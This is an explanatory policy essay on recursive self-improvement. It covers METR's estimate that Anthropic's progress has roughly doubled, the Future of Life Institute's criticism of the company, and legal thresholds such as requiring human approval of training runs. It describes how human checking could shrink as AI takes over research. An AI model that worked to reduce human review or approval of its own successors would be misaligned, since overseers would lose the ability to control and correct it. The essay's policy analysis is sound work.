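The self-improvement loop begins with routine work, when a researcher asks a model to write the code for an experiment, run it and report the result. Some experiments reveal a better way to train models, and the company uses it to build the next one. That model can handle longer pieces of research, so the researcher hands over more of the work, perhaps eventually including the choice of experiments. In time, people checking the results become the slowest part of the process. A company that fears falling behind its rivals then has a reason to check less, so human involvement can shrink even if nobody decides to remove it.

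Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose one generation of AI takes 12 months to develop and each generation doubles the speed of research. If every generation needs the same amount of research, the next ones take six months, three months and six weeks, and any number of generations would fit into two years. If each generation needs twice as much research as the last, they all take 12 months. The first case can't continue forever, since training takes time and chips are scarce, but it could continue long enough to matter.

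Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that the process has only recently become plausible and that researchers still lack clear frameworks for thinking about its likely outcomes.

### How much AI has sped up Anthropic's progress

The best evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They studied internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

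The main public evidence for METR's estimate that the pace of progress had roughly doubled is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the index gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier results were understated, in which case the true acceleration is smaller, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

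It is harder to tell how much of the acceleration AI itself caused. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR guessed about 80%, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, are a precedent. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found in April that three of four measures of AI progress had sped up, and attributed this to those models. A new kind of model can speed up progress even if people did all the research behind it.

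Readers also have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

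Outsiders could easily have missed the change. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The steady acceleration appears only with unreleased models included. Even Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% this year.

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers themselves, as Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument has two steps:

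- Models improve because developers find better methods and because they use more chips. Suppose that each used to contribute 50 units of progress a year. If total progress doubles from 100 units to 200 while the contribution from chips stays at 50, better methods must contribute 150, three times as much as before.
- Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In a simple economic model where labour and chips matter equally, finding better methods three times as fast with the same chips takes nine times as much labour.

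With less demanding assumptions, the answer falls to about four. Cotra settles on roughly ten because researchers have already used up the easier ideas, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve.

The agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because the economic model is a guess and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents said AI had tripled their speed but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, and METR suspected even these figures were too high. Still, the first step of the argument is little more than arithmetic. If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress without more chips, it must have more than doubled the pace of the search for better methods.

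### The dispute over Anthropic

On 18 November the Future of Life Institute publicised a statement that condemned Anthropic's "reckless bid for technological dominance" and called for people to curb the company's political influence. The institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) lists the psychologist Steven Pinker, the historian Rutger Bregman, and co-founders of xAI and Hugging Face among the signatories. Tegmark and Aguirre also signed.

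They accuse Anthropic mainly of hypocrisy. In September Dario Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement (RSI) must be pursued "very carefully, if at all". The following month Anthropic disclosed in its share-offering documents that Claude, its AI model, was writing over 90% of its own code. Tegmark says the company presents RSI to investors as a "competitive advantage". The institute also objects that Anthropic weakened its safety policy and drafted a federal law that would undermine state rules.

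The charge is somewhat persuasive. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, has put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. If the person leading its alignment research thinks the risk is that high, the company needs a very good reason to speed up.

Tegmark's claim that Anthropic is "the most guilty" AI company is less well supported. METR has not published a comparable measurement of OpenAI, Google or xAI, so outsiders can't tell whether AI speeds up research more or less at those companies than at Anthropic. Critics know about Anthropic's acceleration largely because the company let METR measure it. Other companies have less reason to follow its example if the most open company gets the most blame.

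Aguirre wants Anthropic to stop pursuing recursive self-improvement immediately and push for a law that makes its competitors do the same. The company's leaders had already explained why they would not stop alone. Amodei supports legal speed limits, and Anthropic waits 14 days before putting a new model to work on its successor. These measures go some way towards what Aguirre asked for, but they would only slow recursive self-improvement, not stop it.

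### Where to draw the line

In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay for the Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which arrangements need stronger safeguards. A law could draw the line based on how much of the research AI does, how much AI speeds up progress, or whether people still approve the important steps.

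#### The share of research done by AI

Whether a company has crossed this threshold depends on what an inspector counts. By lines of code, Anthropic is already above 90%. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic considers this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

Suppose a researcher spends ten minutes choosing an experiment, and a model then spends 40 hours writing the code and running it. AI did more than 99% of the work, measured in hours, but a person made the most important decision. If inspectors counted decisions instead, they would first have to agree on which ones were important.

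Limiting AI to writing 50% of code would forbid what many programmers now do every day, including at companies that will never train a frontier model. A company could also easily evade the limit by hiring people to retype the code its models wrote.

#### A measured speed-up

Anthropic has already written a threshold of this kind. Cotra explains that the company's policy treats AI as having "dramatically" accelerated progress when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation is plausibly the cause.

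People who have studied Anthropic disagree about whether it has crossed this line. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of its report, it called it plausible that it had exceeded that factor, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. Anthropic said in its share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration, and Cotra believes it already has.

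The disagreement is not surprising, because METR's confidence interval runs from well below two to well above it. The wording is also open to interpretation. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, then without AI it would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. AI's contribution would be a factor of about 1.6, which is some way short of a doubling.

Staff surveys would not settle the matter. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's employee survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed.

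A speed limit would not forbid any particular kind of work, which is an advantage for ordinary programmers. But a company would learn only after months of measurements that it had broken the law, and no single employee would have done anything illegal. A limit based on each company's past rate would also favour companies that were already improving quickly.

#### The loss of human approval

The third threshold is closest to the Beijing red line and the Global Call's example. A law could require a named person to approve in advance every large training run and every change to how a model trains its successor. Inspectors could check the approvals against the computers' records, and a company would know beforehand what it had to do.

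No developer is publicly known to have crossed this line for a whole generation of models. Anthropic says its engineers still direct and review what Claude writes. Full autonomy alarms people more than AI assistance does. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) quotes a physics professor who calls it "the worst idea in the history of humanity".

Most ordinary work could continue if the rule covered only large training runs and changes to successor systems. For example, a student could still let software choose the settings for a small model overnight. A rule that covered every experiment would ban that, along with automated methods that researchers have used for years.

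The main weakness, as in the British draft, is that people may approve work carelessly. An engineer who used to spend half an hour reviewing a day's code would need four hours to review eight times as much with equal care. The rule also doesn't limit speed. A company could make a decade's progress in a year with a human signature at every step, which might leave nobody outside the company time to react.

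| Threshold | Can inspectors measure it? | Has a company passed it? | Ordinary work it would forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does most of the research | Only after agreeing on what to count | Yes, by lines of code at Anthropic; unclear by decisions | Much of today's programming |
| AI doubles the rate of progress | Roughly, with access to unreleased models | Possibly, at Anthropic | No specific task, but any combination of work that went too fast |
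| People no longer approve major steps | Yes, though not how carefully they approve | No publicly known case | Little, if confined to large runs and successors |

Human approval makes the most sense as the legal rule because a company can obey it and an inspector can check it. A measured speed-up would work better as a warning that leads to more inspectors or a longer wait between models. The warning would have to take effect well below a twofold speed-up, because the measurements are imprecise and arrive late.

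### The case against a limit

A legislator might choose a much worse rule. Casar's answer about how his ban would work suggests that the skinny bill could include the larger bill's precursor on AI research, which could outlaw many of the best models now in use. Campaigners' requests avoid this problem only because they leave governments to define the threshold.

A limit could also slow the safety research needed to lift it. Türk and the Future of Life Institute want RSI to wait until research has made it safe, but safety researchers use the same models as other researchers to write code and run experiments. Exempting safety work from the rule would be hard because a better way of training a model to follow instructions usually also makes the model more useful. This is a good argument against limiting AI's share of research, but a much weaker one against requiring human approval, which would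 let safety researchers keep using the models.

Conitzer analyses whether one party should start RSI when a rival faces the same choice. Much depends on whether the two attempts would fail for the same reasons. Suppose each has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the chances are independent, joining a rival who has already started raises the total risk from 10% to 19%. Holding back therefore avoids 9 percentage points of risk, almost as much as the 10 it would avoid if the rival had waited. If both attempts would succeed or fail together, joining adds no risk, and holding back only gives the rival the lead. Companies that use similar methods might well fail together, which makes restraint by a single company less useful and a rule that binds them all more useful.

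That rule would be hard to enforce abroad. METR needed weeks of inside access to a willing company and still produced a wide range of estimates. American and Chinese companies are unlikely to give each other's evaluators such access.

Finally, the loop may be weak. The 1.4 estimate would mean a modest acceleration, METR's evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, and good ideas may soon become harder to find. In that case, a strict limit would delay better medicines and software to prevent a runaway that would not have happened anyway. But if regulators wait until the acceleration is beyond doubt, they may have very little time to act. Superintelligence is less than a year away on Cotra's simplest extrapolation, which Cotra calls naive, and a legislature can easily take longer than that to pass a law.
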